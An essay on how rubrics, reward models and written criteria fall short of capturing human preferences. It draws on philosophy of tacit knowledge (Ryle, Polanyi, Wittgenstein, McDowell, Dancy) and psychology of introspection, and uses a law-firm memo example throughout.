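# When Human Concept Vocabularies Are Too Poor to Specify What People Want

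## Preferences, features and the ways a vocabulary can fall short

When people steer or grade an artificial intelligence (AI) system, they often describe what they want as a list of features: criteria an answer should meet, principles a model should follow, or concepts a decision should rest on. Such a list can include only what its authors have words for. Philosophers and psychologists have long argued over how much of a person's judgment can be put into words. The question now matters in practice because developers train and test language models against such lists.

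In a hypothetical case, a client wants to get out of a supply contract, and a law firm asks two associates to each write a memo. The firm grades on three written criteria: the memo identifies the governing clause, applies it to the client's facts, and recommends a course of action. Both memos meet all three, but every senior lawyer who reads them prefers the second.

### The vocabulary and the score

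*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls preference a thin concept. Formally, it is only an ordering of two options, but people may use the word to mean a disposition to choose one of them, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. The senior lawyers judge the second memo better, and the firm learns this from which memo they choose. Developers of AI systems also work mostly from people's choices.

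A named feature, or concept, is a property of an option that people have a word or short description for and can recognize from that description. "Recommends a course of action" seems to be one, because a trainee who has never met the senior lawyers can read the phrase and look for the recommendation. The concept vocabulary is the set of named features available for describing what someone wants.

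A rubric draws on that vocabulary. It is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, and a grader (these days often another language model) scores an output against it one criterion at a time. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, write the resulting score as a weighted sum:

score(y) = w₁v₁(y) + w₂v₂(y) + … + wₙvₙ(y)

Here y is the output, each verdict v is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to one. If the firm's criteria have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, both memos score 1. Other weights would not give the memos different scores, because their verdicts are identical.

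Developers can also work from choices directly. A reward model is a model that gives an AI output a score meant to predict how much people would prefer it, and the usual way to build one starts from pairs in which somebody has picked a winner. *CDRRM* (2026) sets out the standard formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a difference of two gives about 0.88. During training, the developer adjusts the scoring function r until the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability, without anyone having to explain those choices. The firm's rubric gives both memos the same score, so using that score as r would predict that each memo is chosen half the time, but the senior lawyers chose the same one every time.

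### Stated part, unstated part and noise

One can write the value that a person's judgment assigns to an output as a sum of three terms:

value(y) = stated(y) + unstated(y) + noise

The stated part is what the listed criteria capture, and the unstated part is everything else about the output that the person responds to. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split without the noise term. Its true reward adds up listed and unlisted criteria, while the trainer's estimate contains only the listed ones. The noise term stands for accidents such as a tired reader or a skipped paragraph, which models of human choice commonly allow for. In the version that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as most common in machine learning, the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its expected value, and one parameter sets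 how reliable the chooser is, from random to perfectly consistent.

Averaging over many judges helps separate noise from the part of their judgment that stated criteria miss. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade open-ended legal answers, reports a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the mean of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging reduces random errors and personal quirks, but it preserves the effect of any property that all the readers respond to. The senior lawyers' unanimity therefore points to something real that the three criteria leave out.

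The unstated part of the lawyers' preferences mixes qualities they would defend with habits they might disown if somebody pointed them out. A whole panel can share a weakness for longer documents, for example. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

A rubric can also omit a criterion that people have words for. Rezaei and colleagues give a chemistry example in which the rubric's only criterion is that an answer on testing for carbon dioxide should mention limewater turning milky. Two answers do this and get full marks, although one usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Any chemist could state the missing criterion, and adding it would repair the rubric.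 *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists missing criteria among nine common ways rubrics fail. Problems with the vocabulary itself are harder to repair than gaps in a particular rubric, and they do not always consist of a missing word.

### A property without a name

Suppose the firm asks the senior lawyers what they like about the second memo. They point to the same two paragraphs and say the memo is "well judged", or that it sounds like it was written by someone who has been through a few of these disputes. The firm then gives a trainee those phrases and ten new memos, and the trainee cannot pick out the ones the senior lawyers would prefer. By the definition above, the phrases do not name the property, even though the lawyers recognize it on sight.

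Some of what people recognize may be tacit knowledge, which shows in what they do or recognize but which they do not, or cannot, fully state. They may also lack a word for something because nobody has needed one yet. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) gives the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and coziness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that develops only over time, as examples of concepts for which other languages have no single word. Chess players can talk briefly about forks and pins because they worked out those terms together over many games and discussions. So if a property has no name today, that is only weak evidence that it can't be named.

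But until the property has a name, a grader limited to named features cannot give credit for it. The same restriction applies inside a model with a concept bottleneck, where the output can depend on the input only through named concepts.

### One name, several readings

Suppose the first memo ends by advising the client to "consider its options, including termination". The grader counts this as recommending a course of action, but the senior lawyers do not, because a client could not act on it. If the formula uses the lawyers' verdict instead, the first memo's score drops to 0.8, which matches their preference. The list needs no new word, because the error was in the grader's verdict.

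People are poor at noticing this kind of mismatch. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 participants questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each participant saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88 percent of the time, but two participants drawn at random agreed only about half the time, so carelessness can't be the main explanation for the disagreement. Participants also expected others to agree with them more often than others did. From the clustering of answers, the researchers estimated that at least ten to thirty distinct variants of common concepts exist in the population. Similarity is an indirect measure of meaning, however, because two people may share a concept and compare it in different respects.

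Written rules for AI systems have the same problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by telling it to be "just", and recommends that developers supplement principles with human decisions on concrete cases. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a model should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85 percent. This was a strict test, because a single dissenter was enough to break unanimity. Telling the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or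 broadly, generally reduced the disagreement, but by an amount that depended on the rule.

Rubrics used by human graders have this problem too. Nagl finds in the research on human grading that a rubric written for the task makes graders' scores differ less, but graders still interpret the same criteria differently.

### Named features, shifting trade-offs

Suppose instead that the firm keeps adding criteria until the list names everything the senior lawyers respond to, and everyone interprets the names the same way. If the grader also knows the occasion, the firm has a complete concept set, meaning a set of named features that contains all the information needed to predict a given judgment. Two of the added criteria are brevity and full treatment of counterarguments, each with a weight of 0.1. The first memo is thorough and the second is short, so they tie again. The lawyers prefer the short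 one because the client's board meets tomorrow. A month before trial they would prefer the thorough one, and no fixed set of weights can produce both rankings.

Movva, in *What's in My Human Feedback*, reports such a reversal in real data. Reddit users prefer responses with informality and jokes, while annotators in two other preference datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, prefer responses without them. The datasets differ in their people as well as their settings, so the reversal may reflect taste as much as context. Either way, a developer who used the same weight for "informal" in every dataset would get the preference backwards in some of them.

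Setting weights separately for each request solves part of this problem. In the method of Yang and colleagues, a language model compares the criteria two at a time, decides which matters more for the request, and derives the weights from those comparisons. In one of their motivating cases, equal weights can let an answer that names the wrong city as the capital of France outscore one that says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. But their weights are the same for every answer to a given request. A weighted sum of separate verdicts therefore cannot make thoroughness count only when the memo has the right clause, unless someone writes that condition as its own criterion.

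Other researchers keep the same list but change how they combine the verdicts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from educational testing to distinguish answers that earn equal points through different patterns of verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues compared a fixed weighted sum with a judge model that reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. Training with the overall rating produced better models, though Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as more controllable but potentially brittle. Experts do not always choose the right weights. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the less essential requirements. A language model simulated the panel of experts that judged which requirements were essential, so the count depends on how accurate those judgments were.

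### No settled preference

In all the variants so far, the lawyers know which memo they prefer. In this one, a partner reads both and has no preference until a colleague mentions litigation risk. The partner then favors the second memo, but might have favored the first if the colleague had mentioned cost instead.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, and that sometimes those reasons don't settle the choice. They describe preferential gaps, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equal. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. A gap differs from a tie because a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. If the partner considered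 the memos exactly equal, correcting a typo in one would be enough to settle it.

A richer vocabulary would not help here, because the value in the formula does not exist yet. To anyone collecting data, the gap looks like noise, because the partner picks one memo on Monday and the other on Thursday. Collecting more choices would average out noise around a settled value, but it would not supply a value the partner has never formed, and asking may create one.

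### Why developers write criteria down

Despite these difficulties, the main reason to use written criteria rather than train on choices alone is that people can read them. Nagl calls grading auditable when others can check the standard, its application to each exam script and the final decision. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a ranking alone does not provide. *CDRRM* describes the scoring function of a reward model trained on raw choices as an opaque black box. Such a model has no list of criteria, so an engineer who finds that it overrates flattery cannot correct it by deleting a criterion.

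Rubrics have also worked well in training. Gunjal and colleagues improved results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations, by up to 31 percent compared with training on a judge model's direct ratings. HealthBench uses rubrics written by physicians, which favors a model trained on rubrics, but the approach also improved results by up to 7 percent on a multiple-choice science test. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several production models, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

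However, the readable list may be the wrong one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that practicing attorneys recovered an intended order of quality in legal work far better by comparing outputs than by scoring them on rubrics. Some German law examiners set aside points for overall impression to allow for qualities the marking scheme omits. Nagl objects that a second examiner cannot check these points, and would allow at most a small, capped share, perhaps a tenth, awarded with a written reason.

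Whether a tenth is generous or far too little depends on how much of people's preferences a list of named features misses. If the list misses a lot, developers also have to decide how to handle what is missing and how much readability they would give up to capture it.

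## Philosophical arguments that some knowledge cannot be put into rules

Suppose the law firm gives its senior lawyers a year to add every criterion they can think of. Several philosophers have argued that such a list would still fall short, however long the lawyers had. Some argued that a person can know a rule and be unable to use it, and others that people can apply the same rule in different ways. A third argument is that no rule gets every case right, and only this one would mean that the lawyers could never finish.

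### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that people act intelligently only by first considering propositions, such as rules or maxims, and then carrying them out. His main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires an earlier act of considering how to do it, and that the person must do this considering intelligently.
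2. Considering a proposition is itself an act, which people can do well or badly.
3. Each act of considering therefore requires another one before it, and nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.
4. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

Ryle compares this to money: if nobody had any to start with, nobody could get any by borrowing.

A second regress concerns the step from a rule to its use. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a dull opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and applies it clumsily. A further maxim about when to use the others would only give him one more thing to misapply. Ryle finds the same regress in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but does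 not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds, "If these premises are true, the conclusion is true." The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows.

The first regress refutes the view that skilled people must consciously run through their rules, but a defender of rules can give up that view. The defender can say instead that the chess player knows the maxims implicitly, and that they guide his play without his thinking of them. Ryle calls this move a "shuffle" and answers that a fool could have all the same knowledge, implicit or not, and still play like a fool. Philosophers still disagree about what implicit knowledge is, and whether Ryle's answer works depends on that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, critics who restate the dispute in terms of mental representations beg the question against him.

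Even if Ryle is right, he has not shown that anyone's standards are impossible to describe. He says it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also thinks people can extract rules from a practice once somebody is good at it, as cookbook writers do. A rubric for memos could be a description of that kind. But Ryle does give the firm a reason to worry that the grader may have the description and lack the skill to apply it.

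### Knowing a fact "this way"

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued, starting from grammar, that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact. If Hannah knows where to find a bicycle, she knows of some place that she can find a bicycle there. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same construction, so it should mean that she knows of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

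An obvious objection is that Hannah could watch a cyclist, think correctly "that is a way for me to ride", and still fall off when she tries. Stanley and Williamson replied that to know how to ride, she must think of the way of riding in a practical manner, roughly as "this way", and not just as what she sees the cyclist doing. They compared her to a man who sees in a mirror that someone's trousers are on fire but does not realize they are his own. Once he realizes this, he thinks about the same trousers in a new way and acts very differently.

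They also answered the regress argument. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob automatically, and in doing so uses the knowledge that turning it will open the door. Using knowledge of a fact does not require a separate act of considering it, so no chain of earlier acts begins.

This argument seriously weakens the case for two separate kinds of knowledge, which Snowdon also questions in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. Critics reply that the "practical manner" is just the ability to ride under another name, since little else separates the Hannah who can ride from the one who falls off. But even if Stanley and Williamson are right, some knowledge of facts may be impossible to write down. When a senior lawyer points to a paragraph and thinks, "Handle the risk this way," her thought is about something in plain view, and it is true or false. If she copies those words into the rubric, a trainee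 who later reads them without seeing the paragraph learns nothing. So her skill could consist entirely of knowing facts that no sentence would pass on.

### Attending from and attending to

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, held that "we can know more than we can tell". *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains this through the structure of attention. People can recognize a face among thousands but usually cannot tell how. In Polanyi's terms, they attend from the features to the face, with focal awareness of the face and only subsidiary awareness of the features they rely on.

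A small experiment shows the difference. If a person looks at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper and moves the finger back and forth, it seems to swell as it comes closer. The paper hides the surroundings that normally help keep the finger's apparent size constant. The person had been using those surroundings without attending to them.

Polanyi argues that the content of tacit knowledge cannot be stated explicitly. People cannot experience some of the clues it relies on, such as the contractions of their eye muscles. They could observe other clues, but these stop functioning as clues once people turn their attention to them, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyze himself. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables but could not identify the syllables.

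That conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. They show that people may be unable to report what they are relying on while they rely on it. Somebody else could still work it out. Polanyi does so himself when he gives the rule for staying upright on a bicycle:

r ∝ v²/α

Here α is the angle of imbalance, v is the speed, and r is the radius of the curve the rider must steer. At a given imbalance, a rider going twice as fast needs a curve with four times the radius. Polanyi argues that nobody learns to ride from this formula, and he is surely right. But an engineer with a film of the ride could use the formula to check whether the rider corrected properly. Likewise, a rubric only has to describe good performance well enough for someone to recognize it, without teaching anyone to perform.

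Polanyi also claims that applying any explicit knowledge depends on tacit understanding, and this claim is harder to answer. Someone who has memorized a driving manual must still find the parts of the car and match the words to them, and no manual does this for the reader.

### One rule, different applications

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about even the simplest rules. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) retells Wittgenstein's example of someone told to "add 2". He writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. The numbers he wrote up to 1000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that".

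Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein presents a version of the argument about addition. Kripke imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. He defines a function, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The person's past answers fit both functions. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5, and Kripke asks what makes it true that the person meant addition all along. Remembering a more basic instruction, such as "count the two heaps together", does not answer the question, because "count" can also be interpreted in strange ways.

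The argument is that every explanation of a rule is finite, and any finite set of explanations and examples fits more than one way of continuing. A rule for interpreting the rule is only another finite explanation, so stating a rule does not determine how to apply it. Kripke drew the skeptical conclusion that no fact about an individual settles what he meant, and held that talk of meaning rests on agreement in a community. McDowell rejects the skepticism. He thinks people are right to be confident that their neighbors will write 1002 after 1000 when adding 2, but that this confidence rests on shared human reactions, including a shared sense of which things are similar.

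The argument applies equally to "add 2" and "be just", so it cannot show that one is harder to write down than the other. Nearly everyone who has learned arithmetic follows "add 2" by writing 1002 after 1000. Finding out how much people diverge in applying a particular rule requires observing them.

The health department of King County, which includes Seattle, did this with its food-safety inspectors. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes a four-month trial in which researchers randomly chose half the inspectors to visit restaurants in pairs one day a week. The two inspectors in each pair scored violations of the same code separately, then compared their results. In 60 percent of the inspections they cited major code items differently, although they had seen identical conditions. Ho reports that two inspectors saw the same Caesar dressing made with raw eggs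 and disagreed about whether it was a violation. The 60 percent counts whole inspections, so agreement on any single item may have been much higher.

Inspectors had plenty of written guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration's model food code runs to nearly 800 pages. But Ho points out in *Does peer review work?* that health codes are also vague, requiring, for example, "adequate spacing" between foods. Ho says that inspectors disagreed about how serious a risk was as well as about what the words meant, whereas Ho and Elias stress that inspectors cited violations differently even when they agreed about the risks.

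Comparing cases made the inspectors more consistent. They met every week to go over photographs from the field and the items that caused the most confusion. Detected violations rose by 17 to 19 percent, mainly because inspectors who had rarely cited anything began citing more. The spread between inspectors narrowed but remained substantial. This fits McDowell's view that people learn to apply a rule in the same way by sharing cases. But the county also wrote new standards for the infractions that inspectors scored inconsistently, so part of the improvement may have come from better rules.

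### Codes and the next case

Suppose the county replaced "adequate spacing" with "ten centimeters". Two inspectors would now agree, but they would have to cite a kitchen that keeps raw chicken five centimeters from the salad behind a solid partition, and pass one where the chicken drips from a shelf half a meter above the salad. The county could add an exception for partitions and a rule about shelves, but the next unusual kitchen might require yet another change.

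McDowell thinks that in ethics this process has no end. His subject is virtue, which he describes as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires. A kind person usually spares other people's feelings, but sometimes sees that someone's rights matter more. McDowell's argument that nobody can turn this sensitivity into a code has the following steps:

1. If a virtuous person's knowledge were a code, the right verdict in each case would follow from the code and the facts.
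2. However carefully people draw up a code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, even though they have not changed their minds.
3. Therefore no code states what the virtuous person knows.

The argument depends on the premise that such cases will always turn up. McDowell supports this premise with Aristotle's remark that the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part, and says that anyone without a prejudice in favor of codes should find it plausible. The long record of failed codes also supports the premise, but it covers only codes that people have tried. A believer in codes can add each failure to the code as an exception and maintain that the exceptions will run out.

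McDowell uses Wittgenstein to undermine one reason for thinking that a complete code must exist, which is the common assumption that only a formula could keep a person's judgments consistent. Even in a number series, applying the formula depends on shared reactions. So someone who runs out of arguments in a hard case and says "But don't you see?" may be right without knowing any formula, even an unspoken one. This doesn't prove that no complete code exists.

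McDowell thinks a skillful description can still help someone see such a situation differently, although it does not force agreement as a proof would. By talking through a dozen memos with a trainee, the senior lawyers could teach much that they could never put into a checklist.

McDowell's account also conflicts with the weighted sum that graders use. When courage requires a person to stay, the courageous person does not see the danger as any reason to leave. The danger is "silenced", whereas in a weighted sum it would keep a fixed weight and be outweighed by something else.

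### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of moral particularism, went further. He argued for holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favor of an option in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy held that moral reasons work the same way. That an act would keep a promise usually counts in its favor, but may not if the promise was to do something wicked.

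Dancy moved from holism to the view that moral thought does not need a supply of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes principles, on this view, as at best crutches that a morally sensitive person could do without. To get there from holism, one has to assume that a principle gives each feature a fixed direction. Some principles do, but a principle can also mention two features together. Take the firm's criterion of thoroughness, which counted for a memo a month before trial and against it the day before a board meeting. Let t be 1 if the memo is thorough and 0 if not, and let m be 1 if the client has a month to read it and 0 if the client has a day:

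contribution of thoroughness = 0.1 × t × (2m − 1)

A formula can add 0.1 to a thorough memo's score when a month is available and subtract 0.1 when only a day is. The formula is still a rule, even though thoroughness counts for the memo in one case and against it in the other, as holists claim it can.

Holism therefore rules out fixed weights for single features, but not rules in general. These rules get long, however. With 20 yes-or-no criteria, 190 pairs might interact in this way, and if any combination might matter, there are 1,048,576 to consider. A follower of Dancy would add that the conditions depend on further conditions. For example, the trial may be a month away, but this client never reads past the second page.

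### The argument from patterns

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that the conditions cannot go on forever, because the people who apply moral words are finite. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their reasoning in detail:

1. People learn a word such as "right" or "game" from a limited number of examples.
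2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. Finite learners could not do this unless the cases had something in common for them to pick up.
4. So some pattern unites the cases, even if it is enormously complex.

Wittgenstein said that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping resemblances. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that overlapping resemblances are a pattern too. If some games have feature F₁, others have F₂ and the rest have F₃, then every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. They also argue that words apply because of how things are, so if two acts are alike in every respect describable without moral terms, nobody can sensibly call one right and the other wrong. If right acts had nothing in common at that level, they add, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" as consistently as they do.

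This reasoning works equally well outside ethics, for instance if the senior lawyers also agree about memos that are new to them.

Tsu raises several objections. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch explained this by saying that people have learned the features of typical birds, not a property that all birds share. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests that people learn generalizations with exceptions, such as "birds fly", and learn when to drop them. These are good objections to the claim that all the cases share one property. They are weaker against the claim that there is a pattern, because a programmer could write down a procedure for comparing a thing with typical examples or for applying a default with exceptions.

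Tsu takes a further, more troublesome objection from McDowell. The acts that people call pious may have in common only that people with a certain upbringing respond to them in the same way. There would then be a pattern, but describing it would require describing those people as well.

*Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith* (2008) notes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith, who oppose particularism, allow that the pattern may be unknown, and knowable only in principle. Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that nobody has produced one even for "game". But people may learn a pattern that they cannot articulate, and this is the case for someone writing a rubric to worry about.

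A pattern can be fully specified and still have no short description. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible cases, and a table with a one-bit verdict for each case states a pattern completely. There are far more possible tables than short descriptions, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. People could never have learned most of these patterns from examples, so human judgment must follow one of the more orderly ones. But that pattern only has to be orderly enough to fit in a brain, which holds much more than a page of criteria. A reward model's scoring function is also fully written down, but as a very long list of numbers.

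How short a description can be also depends on the words available. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, observe that tin openers are physical objects, yet physics has no way of grouping them together. Everyday language can describe the group in five words, as "a tool for opening tins". Whatever guides the senior lawyers may be hard to describe briefly because we lack a word for what the cases have in common. If so, a new term could make the description much shorter. The arguments so far neither rule this out nor guarantee that such a term exists.

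### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In a 2010 book on tacit and explicit knowledge, the sociologist Harry Collins sorted tacit knowledge by why it stays unsaid. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of relations between people, who may keep secrets, assume that others know what they know, or not realize that a detail matters. In the 1970s Collins had studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. One detail that mattered was the length of an electrical lead, which some builders had got right without knowing it was important. With enough effort, people could write down any one piece of relational tacit knowledge, but never all of it at once. If the senior lawyers like the second memo because they know that the client's chairman distrusts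 footnotes, a single question from the trainee might reveal this.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Scientists can write this knowledge down, as Polanyi's formula shows, and engineers can build a machine that uses it. Human riders react too slowly to follow the formula. Collins remarked that a person could balance by following the instructions on an asteroid with almost no gravity, where a bicycle would fall slowly. This kind of knowledge can therefore be put into words, but riders still have to practice.

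Collins's third kind of tacit knowledge is collective. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes balance, but also a sense of when a driver's glance means "go ahead", which differs between cities and changes over time. Collins located this knowledge in the society rather than in any one rider. People acquire it by taking part in that society, and he thought nobody knew how to make it explicit. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that written criteria missed more of a shared preference where more people took part in the judgment. This fits Collins's idea, though they do not claim that what the criteria missed is tacit knowledge.

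Collective knowledge is the best candidate for knowledge that no list could ever capture, though the obstacle may be that the list would need constant updating, not that the knowledge can't be put into words. The quality that makes a memo sound experienced is probably collective knowledge, since it depends on what lawyers currently write and what has recently become a cliché. A patient observer could describe much of that quality for one firm in one year. But once every associate had read the description and started following it, the senior lawyers would begin to find the features it described clichéd, and the observer would have to start again.

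## What psychology shows about stated reasons and expert judgment

The observer would probably begin by asking the senior lawyers what they respond to. Psychologists have tested such answers since the 1970s and found many of them wrong. They have also found that a formula using a few named features often predicts better than an expert who has studied the whole case. The first finding seems to count against written criteria, but the second seems to support them.

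### Wrong reasons for real choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

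In another of their studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later did a word association task. Students who had memorized "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box.

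Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering how they chose. If so, an outsider with the same theories should explain the choice equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a file on an applicant for a counseling job and rate her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, and the readers then said how each fact had affected their ratings. These reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for intelligence, but −0.31 for likability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Other women, who had not read the file, guessed how such facts would affect their judgments, and their answers were similar and about as accurate.

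This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each correlation covers only five facts and compares group averages, which could hide a reader who knew exactly what had influenced her. Critics who reanalyzed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

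Another problem with the stocking study is that position itself may not have influenced the shoppers, as Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. The shoppers may have moved from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead to the rightmost pair. A philosopher's commentary on their article adds that, with no difference in quality to report, any reason the shoppers gave about quality had to be wrong. People might explain their choices much better when they have a real reason. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply in another commentary that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had been too far-reaching, according to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*.

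Even at face value, these experiments do not show that people lack words for what influences their choices. "On the far right" describes the feature in ordinary words, and the researchers found its effect by counting choices. If the senior lawyers favor long memos without realizing it, their explanations may not mention length, but a record of their choices could reveal it. The experiments are therefore a reason not to base a rubric on interviews alone, but they don't show that the rubric must stay incomplete.

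### When giving reasons changes the choice

Asking for reasons may also alter the preference. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students rated five strawberry jams, some after writing down why they liked or disliked each one. The ratings of students who had not analyzed their reasons correlated 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had. These figures come from *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from a later book by Newell and Shanks.

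A second study looked at 243 students choosing college courses. Some students analyzed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course, a procedure closer to a rubric. Both groups then made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating many attributes makes people's judgments more moderate, so they distinguish less between the options.

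However, a student who disagrees with professional tasters about jam is not necessarily wrong. The timing of the writing may also have mattered, because most students tasted all five jams before writing anything and had to rely on memory. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

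Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used a better standard by measuring whether people were still happy with their own choice weeks later. They showed 43 female undergraduates five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then privately chose a poster to take home.

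Of the women who had not analyzed their reasons, 95 percent took an art poster, compared with 64 percent of those who had. About 25 days later, the researchers telephoned to ask whether each woman still had her poster, had hung it, planned to keep it and liked it, and what price she would want for it. The women who had analyzed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of the art posters was hard to put into words, while the good points of the humorous posters were easy to state. The women gave about two reasons for liking each humorous poster and one for disliking it, but their reasons for and against the art posters were more evenly balanced. Their ratings then followed their reasons closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. Weeks later, they had presumably stopped thinking about those reasons and gone back to their usual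 way of looking at pictures.

If this explanation is right, naming some features of an option, as written criteria do, can draw attention away from features that people have no words for. But nobody measured those other features, and only eight women chose a humorous poster after giving reasons. The loss of satisfaction appeared mainly among women who had taken fewer art courses, although the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable. Senior lawyers have spent decades discussing memos, so they may resemble the women who had learned to talk about pictures.

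Researchers have also claimed more broadly that deliberation makes choices worse. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) report five experiments in which deliberation made people's preferences less consistent. In earlier work by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 60 percent of people picked the best of four cars after a distracting task, compared with 25 percent after conscious deliberation. Many laboratories could not reproduce that result. In a later experiment with almost 400 participants, about 60 percent chose the best option whether or not they had been distracted. The failure of this broader claim makes small studies like those of jams and posters look less secure, but it does not refute their findings, which concern putting reasons into words.

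### People can often say how much a listed feature matters

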